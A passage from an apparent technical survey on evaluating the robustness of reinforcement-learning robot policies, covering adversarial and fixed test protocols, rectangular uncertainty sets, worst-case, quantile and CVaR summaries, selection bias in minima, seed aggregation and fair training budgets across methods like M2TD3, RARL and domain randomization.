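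*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares attackers trained with different algorithms. Against a standard SAC ant, one type of attack reduced the return to −1,953 when SAC trained the attacker and to −725 when PPO did. Against one of the paper's robust policies, the PPO attacker was stronger, with a return of 1,738 compared with 4,710 under the SAC attacker. Testing that policy only against SAC attackers would have greatly overstated its robustness.

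Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found the same problem with training settings such as learning rates, since those that produced the strongest attackers against one algorithm were often ineffective against another. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 that they describe as typical. These were also observation attacks. Training that many adversaries for 5 million steps each would take over 11 billion steps for a single agent, so a test of changed dynamics will usually be limited to a handful of settings, tuned separately for each method.

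An adversary trained against one policy can be run against all the others, provided that it takes the same inputs. If it lowers another policy's return more than the adversary trained against that policy did, that adversary's training failed, and the lower score replaces the old one. This check takes little compute because it needs no further training. With 50 policies and one adversary for each, running all 2,500 pairings for ten episodes each takes 25,000 episodes, half of what RRLS needs for one method on one robot.

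A more powerful adversary can always copy a weaker one, so the true worst-case return cannot rise when the adversary's limits widen. In Xie and colleagues' test, AT50 lasted 19.04 months when the disease model changed at random every month, and 19.13 months when an adversary chose it in a tenth of the months. The adversary could have matched the first result by choosing at random. The difference is tiny and may be noise, but this adversary did no more damage than random changes did.

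A good final check is to run the adversary against a working policy with a planted flaw, such as a rule that switches off the motors whenever the torso leans forward at a certain speed. An adversary that can't find this flaw is unlikely to find subtler ones.

### Constant parameters and parameters that change at every step

Suppose a hopper makes a single hop with two states, push-off and landing. It earns 100 for completing the hop and nothing if it falls. Its torso mass can be anywhere from light to heavy. A light torso makes push-off easy but landing difficult, because the hopper bounces, and a heavy one does the opposite. The chances of success change evenly between these extremes:

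| Torso | Push-off succeeds | Landing succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 90% | 50% |
| Heaviest | 50% | 90% |

If the mass stays constant, the expected return with the lightest torso is 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45. With the heaviest it is also 45, and with a torso halfway between them it is 49. The static worst case is therefore 45.

If an adversary can choose the mass anew in each state, it makes the torso heavy for push-off and light for landing, and the expected return drops to 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. No constant mass gives a return this low. The adversary has combined a heavy robot's poor push-off with a light robot's poor landing, but no real robot could change mass between the two.

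An uncertainty set is rectangular if it allows this kind of combination. Formally, it is (s, a)-rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of all the others:

P = product over all (s, a) of P(s, a)

The set of hoppers with one constant mass is not rectangular, because a torso that is heavy at push-off must also be heavy at landing. The set becomes rectangular if we add every hopper whose mass can vary between states, including the physically impossible one with different masses at push-off and landing.

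Theorists like rectangular sets because such sets let them find the worst case one state at a time, working backwards from the end. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), robust Markov decision processes without that structure are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently. With a rectangular set, the worst case is also the same whether nature fixes one transition model in advance or chooses again at every step. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) describes the non-rectangular alternative as requiring nature to use the same model every time a state recurs.

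Real masses and frictions don't form rectangular sets, so the static and time-varying worst cases differ. Zouitine and colleagues note that algorithms trained against step-by-step adversaries may therefore produce policies that are suboptimal for the static objective. For example, a policy trained for a torso that changes weight mid-hop may be too cautious for one whose weight is high but constant.

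An adversary that can set the parameters at the start and change them at every step could hold them at the worst constant values. If the agent's score against it is higher than the lowest score found by a static search over the same ranges, the adversary is too weak.

### Limiting how fast parameters may change

Between a constant mass and one that jumps at every step lies a mass that drifts. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* limits the change in the parameters ψ from one step t to the next:

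‖ψ(t+1) − ψ(t)‖ ≤ L

At L = 0 the parameters are constant, and a large enough L lets them change by any amount within their ranges. If the mass in the single-hop example can change by only a tenth of its range between push-off and landing, the worst case is 43, much closer to the static 45 than to the unrestricted 25.

The paper rescales every parameter range to run from 0 to 1 and tests with L = 0.001, so a parameter would need a full 1,000-step episode to cross its range. The hopper's friction, for example, can change by at most 0.0029 per step. The researchers trained a TD3 adversary against each frozen policy, using five robots with three uncertain parameters each and ten seeds per method. The adversary's inputs were the robot's state, the policy's action and the current parameters. The table shows scores averaged over the five robots, again scaled so that plain TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is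 1. TC-M2TD3 is M2TD3 trained against a rate-limited adversary.

| Method | Rate-limited adversary | Static worst case | Static average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

Domain randomization outperforms M2TD3 against the rate-limited adversary but does worse in the static worst case. RARL outperforms plain TD3 in the static worst case but not against the adversary. TC-M2TD3 has a large advantage against the adversary but only matches M2TD3 in the static worst case.

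The rate-limited scores resemble the static averages much more closely. The twelve methods the paper compares, including some that can observe the physical parameters, rank in exactly the same order on both. This is probably because an adversary this slow can't change the parameters much within one episode, so their starting values largely determine the result. The test may be realistic for slow drift, but a high score is weak evidence of good performance under the worst conditions in the set.

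The limit L should therefore come from the process being modelled. A motor changes over minutes as it warms up, and the rate can be measured. Ground friction can change all at once, as when a robot steps from concrete onto ice. A test that includes both needs a separate limit for each parameter.

### When to use which protocol

A fixed protocol suits comparisons that others will repeat, because they can add a method without retraining anything and the result doesn't depend on how well someone tuned an adversary. It is also the only sensible way to estimate average return, since an adversary's choices don't represent any distribution of real conditions.

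An adversarial protocol is useful for finding failures, especially before a policy controls an expensive or dangerous machine. It is most useful where a grid is impractical, as with the ant's six force components, and where timing matters, as with a push just before landing. Any failure it finds is conclusive, because the evaluator can replay the episode and see the robot fall under permitted conditions. If it finds none, the strength of the evidence for robustness depends on how good the adversary is at finding failures.

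For wear, payloads and manufacturing differences, a static search over a few parameters is usually enough. It also avoids the physically impossible robots that an adversary can create by changing parameters at every step. Testing against gusts, shoves and patchy floors calls for a best-response adversary.

Many evaluators will want to use both protocols, running the fixed list on every policy and the adversaries only on the few that might be deployed. They can add any damaging perturbations the adversaries find to the fixed list for the next round of policies. They should keep the trained adversary as well as the recorded parameter values, because a shove that hit the old policy as it was landing may hit the new one harmlessly in mid-air when replayed at the same time step.

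## Reporting worst-case and average results

A test produces one return for each policy in each condition. That can be 1,000 returns per policy, so most papers reduce them to one or two numbers. The choice of summary can change how the policies rank, and so can small choices in the calculation, such as whether to average over training seeds before or after taking the minimum.

### Seven summaries of the same returns

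J(p) is a policy's expected return in condition p, and p₀ is the nominal environment. The returns in the K tested conditions, sorted from lowest to highest, are J₁, …, J_K. For a share α of the conditions, such as 5 percent, m is α·K rounded up to a whole number.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | J(p₀) | How well does the policy do when nothing has changed? |
| Average return | (J₁ + … + J_K) / K | How well does it do over the tested conditions as a whole? |
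| Worst-case return | J₁ | What return does it reach in every tested condition? |
| Low quantile | J_m | What return does it reach once we ignore the few worst conditions? |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | (J₁ + … + J_m) / m | How well does it do, on average, in its worst conditions? |
| Percentage degradation | 100 · (J(p₀) − J(p)) / J(p₀) | What share of its nominal return does it lose in condition p? |
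| Regret | specialist's return in p − J(p) | How much more could a policy trained only for p collect? |

The formula for the average gives every condition equal weight. If some conditions are more common than others, each return needs a weight equal to its condition's probability.

Suppose an evaluator tests three hopper policies at five torso masses, from normal to twice normal, and also trains a specialist policy for each mass.

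| Torso mass | 1 (nominal) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3,200 | 3,100 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Policy B | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 |
| Policy C | 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Specialist | 3,300 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 2,700 | 1,900 |

With α at 40 percent, the quantile is the second-lowest return and the CVaR is the mean of the two lowest. In a real test with hundreds of conditions, an α of 5 or 10 percent would be more common.

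| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 3,200 | 2,100 | 2,700 | A |
| Average return | 2,300 | 1,960 | 2,100 | A |
| Worst-case return | 400 | 1,700 | 1,200 | B |
| 40 percent quantile | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,600 | B |
| 40 percent CVaR | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,400 | B |
| Largest degradation | 88% | 19% | 56% | B |
| Largest regret | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,100 | C |

Policy A is the best choice for a robot that rarely carries a heavy load. It has the highest average until the heaviest torso makes up 36 percent of cases, with the other four masses equally likely. At that point C overtakes it. B is the safest choice if any of the five masses might occur and a fall is expensive.

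C has the smallest maximum regret because its return is never very far below a specialist's. B's largest regret is 1,200, on the normal torso. Maximum regret is therefore useful for identifying policies that are robust only because they are conservative in every condition. However, it requires a specialist for every condition, and an undertrained specialist makes the regret too small or even negative. Average regret always ranks the policies in the same order as average return, because the specialists' mean return is the same for all three.

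A's quantile is only 100 below B's because the quantile doesn't depend on how far A's return falls with the heaviest torso. If A's return there were −400, its quantile would still be 1,800. CVaR does depend on the size of that drop, and adding or removing a single condition changes it less than it changes the minimum.

CVaR can be computed over conditions or over episodes, so a paper has to state which it uses. Suppose a policy returns 3,000 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth, regardless of the mass. Its expected return is 2,720 in every condition, so its CVaR over conditions is also 2,720, but its 10 percent CVaR over episodes is 200.

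### How much one condition can matter

If the evaluator had stopped at 1.75 times the normal mass, the worst-case returns would have been 1,800 for A, 1,900 for B and 1,600 for C. A would have moved from last place to second because the evaluator left out one condition. Its lead in average return would also have grown, from 200 over C to 450.

A worst-case score should therefore be reported with the condition in which it occurred. If all three policies score lowest at the edge of the range, as here, their worst-case scores depend largely on where that edge is set. The specialist's 1,900 at that edge is also worth reporting. When only one or two parameters vary, a plot of return against mass or a heatmap is better still, because readers can take any minimum or average they want from it.

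### Five methods on RRLS

The static results from Zouitine and colleagues are the clearest published example of the two main measures disagreeing. They come from the ready-made three-parameter grids, again with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1. The number after each ± is the standard deviation over ten training runs. Here are the worst-case scores:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
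|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.34 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0 ± 0.21 | 0 ± 2.27 | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.60 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 ± 1.16 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.27 | 1 ± 0.16 | 1 ± 0.65 | 1 ± 3.32 | 1 ± 0.63 | 1 ± 1.01 |
| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 ± 0.73 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |

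And the average scores over the same grids:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.49 | 0 ± 0.22 | 0 ± 0.83 | 0 ± 1.36 | 0 ± 0.51 | 0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | 1.65 ± 0.05 | 2.31 ± 0.27 | 2.08 ± 0.49 | 1.15 ± 2.47 | 1.22 ± 0.34 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.11 | 1 ± 0.19 | 1 ± 0.55 | 1 ± 1.43 | 1 ± 0.65 | 1 ± 0.59 |
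| RARL | 0.69 ± 0.13 | −1.30 ± 0.54 | −0.99 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 1.92 | −0.35 ± 0.83 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 ± 0.03 | −0.58 ± 0.17 | −0.85 ± 0.001 | −0.83 ± 0.24 | −1.08 ± 0.01 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

M2TD3 scores higher than domain randomization in the worst case (1.0 to 0.52) but lower on average (1.0 to 1.68), as their training objectives would predict. The trade-off is clearest for the ant. In the worst environment, M2TD3 has a raw return of 2,323 and domain randomization has 20, but over the whole grid domain randomization averages 7,501 and M2TD3 averages 5,577.

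The evidence for this trade-off is stronger for domain randomization's lead on the average than for M2TD3's lead in the worst case. The spread in the "Mean" column is the average of the five spreads to its left, not the uncertainty of the mean. If we treat the runs as independent and combine the spreads accordingly, M2TD3's worst-case lead is about 1.4 standard errors, and domain randomization's lead on the average is about 3.5. M2TD3's worst-case lead is clear only on the ant. It is suggestive on the walker and well within the noise on the hopper and the humanoid, and there is no lead on HalfCheetah. Domain randomization's lead on the average is clear on the ant, HalfCheetah and the hopper.

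RARL does better than plain TD3 in the worst case but scores 0.30 lower on average. The drop is clear on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but RARL does better than TD3 on Ant by both measures. Zouitine and colleagues take this as a sign that robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use. That conclusion seems fair for a user who expects a mixture of conditions.

The original paper's text contradicts its tables, and the tables are the better source. According to the text, RARL beats domain randomization in the worst case on HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker, and loses elsewhere. In the tables, RARL is ahead only on the ant and the humanoid, and its lead on the humanoid is much smaller than the noise. The text also says that RARL beats TD3 on average only on the humanoid, but the tables show that it does so on the ant too.

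### What one unit of a normalized score is worth

An ant's returns run into the thousands and those of the humanoid that stands up into the tens of thousands, so averaging raw returns over robots would mostly measure the humanoid. Zouitine and colleagues put the robots on one scale with

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

where v is the method's raw return. A score of 0.5 means that the method improved on TD3 by half as much as M2TD3 did. The absolute value in the denominator keeps better methods higher even where M2TD3 does worse than TD3.

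The two tables divide scores by different denominators. On the walker, one unit of score equals 2,100 points of return in the worst case but only 1,346 on average. Domain randomization's walker score more than doubles, from 0.57 in the worst case to 1.22 on average, although its raw improvement over TD3 grows only from 1,204 to 1,646 points. The difference between a score in one table and a score in the other is therefore not meaningful.

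A small denominator also magnifies noise. In the humanoid's worst case, M2TD3 beat TD3 by 7,324, at returns of around 70,000. The standard deviation over runs was 24,317 for M2TD3 and 16,607 for TD3, so the standard error of that gap is about 9,300. The gap, which serves as the unit of measurement, is therefore smaller than its standard error, and another ten runs could easily have given a unit half or twice the size. The small unit also makes results look more extreme. M2TD3's spread of 3.32 units is about a third of its return, and NR-MDP's score of −2.22 corresponds to a return 25 percent below TD3's. That one score accounts for most of NR-MDP's mean of −0.58, which would be about −0.18 without the humanoid.

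Chen and colleagues keep the unit fixed by measuring every method, seed and perturbation against the same two reference returns for each task. On their hopper scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, M2TD3's raw returns from RRLS would score about 9 in the worst case and 37 on average, and domain randomization's about 8 and 52. The conversion is rough because the two suites may not use the same version of the hopper. Even so, it shows that the best worst-case method on the hopper, which scores 1.0 on the RRLS scale, barely hops in its worst environment, which is not apparent from the RRLS score.

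Fixed references also cause a problem when a paper averages over tasks, because a score of 100 means different things in different tasks. For the hopper, it is the return of a published expert; for a small maze, the most goals the moving particle could physically reach; for a car-racing game, the score at which the task counts as solved; and for the Pusher arm, the nominal return of plain PPO. A method can therefore pass 100 on the Pusher by slightly improving on PPO, which is impossible in the maze however good the method is. Chen and colleagues don't clip the scores, so values above 100 and below 0 count in their averages.

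Whatever scale a paper uses, it should also report the raw returns, as Zouitine and colleagues do in an appendix, because all the conversions above depend on them.

### Percentages and their starting points

Percentage degradation needs no reference policy, but it divides each policy's loss by that policy's own nominal return, so a policy with a lower return can appear more robust. In the invented example, with the torso at 1.5 times its normal mass, B loses 4.8 percent of its nominal return and A loses 6.3 percent, but A still collects 3,000 and B only 2,000. A hopper that stood still and collected only the bonus for staying upright might show no degradation.

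*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines test-time robustness as percentage degradation. Its method, DROCO, learns only from recordings, a large set from a robot with altered physics and a much smaller set from the robot it will control. The paper compares DROCO with OTDF and IGDF, two earlier methods for the same situation. In one experiment, the large dataset came from a HalfCheetah with a nearly locked joint in its back leg. The researchers then tested all three methods on a HalfCheetah with mildly altered limb sizes. The last two columns are calculated from the nominal scores and the percentages.

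| Method | Nominal score | Degradation | Points lost | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 42.1% | 28.4 | 39.0 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 62.4% | 49.7 | 29.9 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 78.9% | 37.6 | 10.0 |

DROCO lost the least, whether measured in percent or in points, and had the highest final score. But OTDF started 12 points above DROCO, so DROCO's advantage of 20 percentage points in degradation became a lead of only 9 points in final score. The ranking of OTDF and IGDF by degradation depends on the unit, because IGDF lost a larger percentage of its score while OTDF lost more points. OTDF still finished with three times IGDF's score.

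In another of these tests, Qiao and colleagues mildly restricted the joints, and DROCO's score fell by 19.3 percent, from 67.4 to 54.4. If OTDF had lost between 19.3 and 31 percent, it would have counted as less robust under their definition while still scoring higher than DROCO after the change. OTDF actually lost more than half its score, so the conclusion stands, but readers need the nominal scores to see that.

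The same caution applies to a variant of DROCO with a fixed penalty on uncertain outcomes. Qiao and colleagues found that it did slightly worse in the nominal environment and degraded slightly less under perturbation. Part of the smaller drop can come from its lower starting performance.

Percentages of nominal performance are comparable when they share a denominator. Chen and colleagues tested a single policy for their two-armed robot under eight kinds of change, so every percentage was relative to the same nominal score. At the harshest level, the policy kept 95 percent of its nominal performance under altered gravity and 33 percent under image blur. Percentages are also reasonably comparable between policies with similar nominal scores, such as DROCO, OTDF and IGDF, which all began between 94 and 106 on a walking robot.

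Percentage losses fail when zero has no special meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, the return is minus the distance to the goal, so a perfect policy gets 0. If the return falls from −1 to −2, the formula gives a "loss" of −100 percent, and for a perfect policy it divides by zero.

### The lowest of many noisy averages

Suppose a policy has an expected return of 2,000 in each of the 1,000 environments in a grid, so its true worst-case return is also 2,000. The evaluator runs five episodes in each environment, and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500. Each five-episode mean has a standard error of 500/√5, or about 224. Some of the 1,000 means will be too high and some too low, and the minimum will be the one with the largest downward error.

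For independent, normally distributed errors, the expected minimum is

E[lowest mean] ≈ true return − c · σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation between episodes and n the number of episodes per condition. The factor c grows slowly with the number of conditions: it is 1.54 for 10 conditions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In this example the reported worst case would be about 725 too low, or 1,275 instead of 2,000. Running 20 episodes per environment would halve the error to about 360, at four times the cost.

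The error can change how policies rank because it differs between them. It is largest for policies whose return is nearly constant over the set. If a policy returns 3,000 in 999 environments and 1,500 in the last, chance has little influence on which environment comes out lowest, so its reported worst case will be about 1,500. The constant policy has a better true worst case, 2,000, but its reported worst case is only 1,275, so it ranks lower. The error is also larger for policies with noisier returns. If the constant policy's standard deviation were 200 instead of 500, its error would be 290 instead of 725.

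The remedy is to use one set of episodes to find the worst condition and another to measure it:

1. Run the whole grid with a few episodes per condition.
2. Take the 20 or so conditions with the lowest means and run 100 new episodes in each.
3. Pick the lowest of these on the new episodes alone. Its mean is still slightly too low, by up to about 93 in this example, because it is the minimum of 20.
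4. Run that one condition again with fresh episodes and report their mean.

For a grid of 1,000 environments with five episodes each, the second step adds 2,000 episodes to the original 5,000. The final estimate has no selection error for the condition it describes. If that condition is not the worst on the grid, the estimate will on average be slightly above the true minimum, which is a much smaller problem than being 725 below it. The same procedure works for a low quantile or CVaR, which also have selection error, though less of it.

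The average return needs none of this because errors in individual conditions mostly cancel out, and five episodes in each of 1,000 conditions give 5,000 episodes for a single number. A table can therefore contain a very precise average and a biased worst case computed from the same data.

### Minimum of the means or mean of the minima

Each training seed produces a different policy. To give one worst-case score for a method, the evaluator has to combine the seeds s and the conditions p, and there are two natural orders:

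Minimum of seed means: min over p of [ mean over s of J(π_s, p) ]

Mean of seed minima: mean over s of [ min over p of J(π_s, p) ]

Suppose one training run produces a hopper policy that earns a return of 500 with a light torso and 2,500 with a heavy one, and a second run produces a policy with these returns reversed. The mean return over the two runs is 1,500 for each torso, so the minimum of these means is also 1,500. But each policy's worst-case return is 500, so the mean of the worst cases is 500.

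The mean of each run's lowest score across conditions is never higher than the lowest per-condition mean across runs, because each run scores at least as badly in its own worst condition as in any other. The two are equal when all runs share the same worst condition.

The mean of the minima is the relevant number for someone who will train one policy and put it on a robot, because it is the worst-case return to expect from one run of the method. The minimum of the means is relevant to a fleet of robots with separately trained policies, when all of them face the same bad floor and only the fleet's total return matters. A paper that reports the minimum of the means without saying so can make an unreliable method look robust.

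Zouitine and colleagues appear to use the mean of the minima, since they describe their worst-case scores as averages over ten independent runs and report the spread. But elsewhere they describe averaging over seeds and episodes for each environment, which would fit the minimum of the means, so it's worth checking which they used before adding a new method to their table.

Selection error is larger when the evaluator averages each seed's minimum than when the evaluator averages over seeds first and then takes the minimum. With ten runs of the constant policy from the previous example, each seed's minimum is based on five episodes per environment and is about 725 too low, so the mean of those minima is also about 725 too low. Averaging over seeds first gives 50 episodes per environment and reduces the error to about 230. Part of any gap between the two summaries may therefore be noise, and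 the evaluator can find out how much by retesting each seed in its own worst condition.

A third option, the lowest return of any seed in any condition, is a poor choice for the headline score. Adding seeds can lower it but never raise it, so it penalizes more thorough testing.

### Intervals and the number of training runs

Herremans and colleagues give a good small example of reporting uncertainty. They trained five policies per method, averaged 20 episodes for each policy at each parameter value, and plotted the mean with a 95 percent bootstrap interval. They define robustness as a minimum over a set, but they show full curves of return against mass, friction or damping, which are more informative than the minimum alone.

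Bootstrapping five runs means drawing five at random with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and computing their mean. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these means form the interval. The method assumes no particular distribution shape, and it works as easily for a CVaR or a difference between two methods as for a mean. It does not correct the selection error in a minimum, because resampling noisy episodes and taking the minimum again tends to lower it further.

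Each draw has to be a whole training run, with all its conditions and episodes. Suppose that policies from different seeds differ with a standard deviation of 600, and episodes of one policy with a standard deviation of 400. Five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of about 271. Treating the 100 episodes as independent would give 72, making the interval almost four times too narrow. Doubling the episodes per seed lowers the true standard error only to 270, while doubling the seeds lowers it to 192.

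Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few seeds, because five runs rarely include the extremes. If the runs' scores follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true mean roughly 85 percent of the time with five seeds, 90 percent with ten and 93 percent with twenty. For a mean over five runs, Student's t interval, ± 2.78 standard errors, reflects the uncertainty better.

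How many runs are enough depends on the difference one hopes to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

runs ≈ 7.85 · (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations over seeds. We can apply this to the worst-case returns of M2TD3 and domain randomization in RRLS, taking the published differences as the true ones. On the ant, a handful of runs would do. The walker needs about 23 per method, the humanoid about 240 and the hopper about 440. Zouitine and colleagues used ten, which is more than most. Qiao and colleagues used five, and so did Chen and colleagues, except in the simulator Isaac Lab, where they used three.

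A difference of 29 points of return is too small to justify training 440 hoppers. It is reasonable to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well in the hopper's worst case. Researchers can show this by reporting an interval for the difference, which is better than reporting a separate interval for each method because separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

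### What the suites report by default

RRLS supports both main measures most directly. Its published results give the minimum and mean over each ready-made grid. Percentage degradation can't be calculated from these results because they don't include the nominal return, and regret can't be calculated because there are no specialists.

Gu and colleagues define the goal in Robust-Gymnasium as the highest expected return under whatever the disruptors do. This is an average over the noise when the disruptors are random, and the return against a particular adversary when one is adversarial, which may be above the worst case if that adversary is weak. The basic objective doesn't take a minimum over a set, so users who want a worst-case return over, say, torso lengths have to list the lengths and take the minimum themselves. ODRL reports one normalized return per task.

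RobustRLlib's headline scores are averages. Chen and colleagues first average the configurations for one factor, such as gravity, then the factors within a task, and finally the tasks. This prevents a task with many configurations from dominating, but it gives more weight to each setting in a task that has few. The hopper has 24 altered settings in the online half of the grid and the Fetch arm has eight, so each Fetch setting counts three times as much as each hopper setting. A method could fail completely in one hopper setting and lose only a twenty-fourth of its hopper score. The breakdown into four severity levels helps a little, though each level's score is also an average.

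Chen and colleagues add a separate safety score for two robots in Isaac Lab, and it greatly changes how the methods compare. In one task, a robot arm pulls open a drawer under fourteen conditions outside the reference training range. SPiDR, which adds a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes to domain randomization, opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, and PPO with domain randomization alone succeeded about as often. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted budget in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization alone did so in none.

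## Making the comparison between methods fair

In the worst-case results from RRLS, M2TD3 averages 1.0 over five robots and NR-MDP averages −0.58. This gap may come from the training conditions rather than from M2TD3's minimax training. M2TD3 was trained on robots with altered masses and frictions, over the same ranges as the test, while NR-MDP was trained on a standard robot with an adversary that disturbed only the motors. Methods also differ in base algorithm, training length, amount of tuning and other things unrelated to robustness, any of which can determine a ranking.

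### Access to the test perturbations

Zouitine and colleagues divide robust algorithms into those that interact only with the nominal environment and those that can sample the whole uncertainty set. They note that nominal-only methods score lower because they cannot use transitions from other environments. Offline methods are more limited still, since they have only recorded data.

| Training material | Examples | What is new in a test with altered masses |
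|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | TD3, SAC, PPO, NR-MDP, and ATLA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies observations | Every altered mass |
| Nominal simulator with added forces | RARL in its original form | Every altered mass, although the policy has practised recovering from pushes |
| Simulators with altered masses | Domain randomization, M2TD3, RAPO | Only masses outside the training range |
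| Recordings from the nominal environment | IQL, a standard offline method, and its robust variants | Every altered mass, plus any state missing from the recordings |

A comparison between rows of this table partly measures the value of access, which can be useful to know but is weak evidence of which algorithm makes better use of its access. In RRLS, the natural comparison for NR-MDP is plain TD3, since neither trained on altered masses. Domain randomization, by contrast, has an advantage in average return because RRLS scores it on a uniform grid that almost exactly matches the method's uniform training draws.

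M2TD3 and domain randomization have the same access to the simulator, but only M2TD3's critic takes the current masses and frictions as input. Giving domain randomization's critic the same inputs would help show whether M2TD3's worst-case lead comes from its minimax objective or from the extra information. The policy's inputs would stay the same, so the test would not change.

In RobustRLlib, DR-SAC trains on small changes of up to 10 percent in gravity, body shape and motor strength, the same three factors that Chen and colleagues test on the locomotion robots. It has to extrapolate to the harsher test levels, but it has trained with variation in the quantities that will change, while plain SAC has never trained with a change in gravity. This advantage is legitimate, because a robot builder may well know which quantities will vary, but it needs to be stated next to the score.

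Kim and Sreenath describe their policies as trained under nominal dynamics, which is easy to misread. RAPO collects its episodes in the nominal environment but computes its learning targets with a set of simulators whose physical parameters differ, so comparisons should group it with domain randomization. Their ablation, an experiment that switches off parts of a method, controls well for this access to varied physics. With both robustness components off, RAPO becomes PPO trained on the same mixture of simulators with uniform sampling and the same budget. This version's performance dropped most steeply outside the training range, so access to varied physics cannot explain all of RAPO's advantage.

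*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends stating the training and evaluation environments explicitly, ideally keeping them disjoint, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments. For perturbed dynamics, it helps to say whether the test uses new values of a quantity that varied during training or changes a quantity that did not.

### Base algorithm, memory and planning

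DR-SAC could outscore RARL-PPO on the hopper simply because SAC learns the hopper better than PPO does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, methods that reuse old experience, as SAC does, generally scored higher on the locomotion robots, while methods that learn only from recent experience, as PPO does, scored higher on a maze and a car-racing game. The ranking of the two robust methods could therefore change between tasks because of their base algorithms. RRLS avoids this problem by building all its methods on TD3 with the same network architecture.

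Differences in memory are easy to overlook when comparing methods. ATLA-SA-PPO, a stronger version of ATLA, uses a recurrent network, which carries information between steps, with a history of 100 steps on most tasks. The policy can infer something about the hopper's hidden mass and friction from how the body responded to earlier torques, and adjust its behaviour during the test even though its weights are frozen. Plain PPO in RobustRLlib has no memory, so a gain over it may come from the memory, the adversary or both. Adding a recurrent PPO trained without an adversary to the comparison would separate the two effects.

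Some methods also do more computation during the test. Herremans and colleagues take a trained policy and plan at every step using pessimistic predictions from a learned model of the environment. Their baseline is the same trained policy without planning, which removes differences in training. They also test ordinary planning without the pessimism. On the hopper, often only the pessimistic predictions helped, but on the Reacher arm ordinary planning already improved robustness considerably. Without the ordinary planning control, they would have credited all of the Reacher improvement to pessimism. They also report running times on several kinds of hardware, which matters because a real robot needs its next command within milliseconds.

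### Training budget

RobustRLlib sets the online training budget mainly by base algorithm:

| Methods | Environment steps |
|---|---|
| SAC, DR-SAC, RSC-SAC | 1 million |
| PPO, RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | 2 million |
| ATLA-PPO, ATLA-SA-PPO | about 5 million |

Chen and colleagues give PPO twice as many steps as SAC because it learns less from each one, but PPO still gets less computing time. On the two-legged walker, 2 million PPO steps took 0.8 hours and 1 million SAC steps took 1.6 hours on the same type of graphics card. Whether a comparison should match steps or computing time depends on which is scarce. Steps are scarce when a robot learns on real hardware, and computing time usually is when it learns in a fast simulator.

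The 5 million steps for ATLA are harder to justify. Chen and colleagues kept the official settings and point out that the original ATLA paper also trained plain PPO for about 2 million steps and ATLA for about 5 million. Using the same step counts makes their result comparable with the original, but it also repeats the unequal training. Their learning curves show that PPO improved meaningfully between 1 and 2 million steps, so it might well have kept improving up to 5 million. Training plain PPO for 5 million steps would settle this and take little compute.

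The offline methods also receive different amounts of training. Nine of the twelve make a million gradient updates, but RORL makes 3 million and RAMBO 2 million on the locomotion and door tasks. RFQI, which learns from worst-case predictions about the next state, makes only 500,000. But it uses 1,000 recorded transitions per update, while most of the others use 256, so it processes about twice as much data overall.

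Whether methods have equal budgets depends on what the researchers count. Kim and Sreenath give all their methods the same number of rollout steps, but RAPO also simulates possible next states for each recorded step. With 16 samples, one of the settings they tested, RAPO simulates 16 extra transitions for every one in the rollout budget. They acknowledge the extra computation. With the same total number of simulated transitions, PPO with domain randomization could train for much longer.

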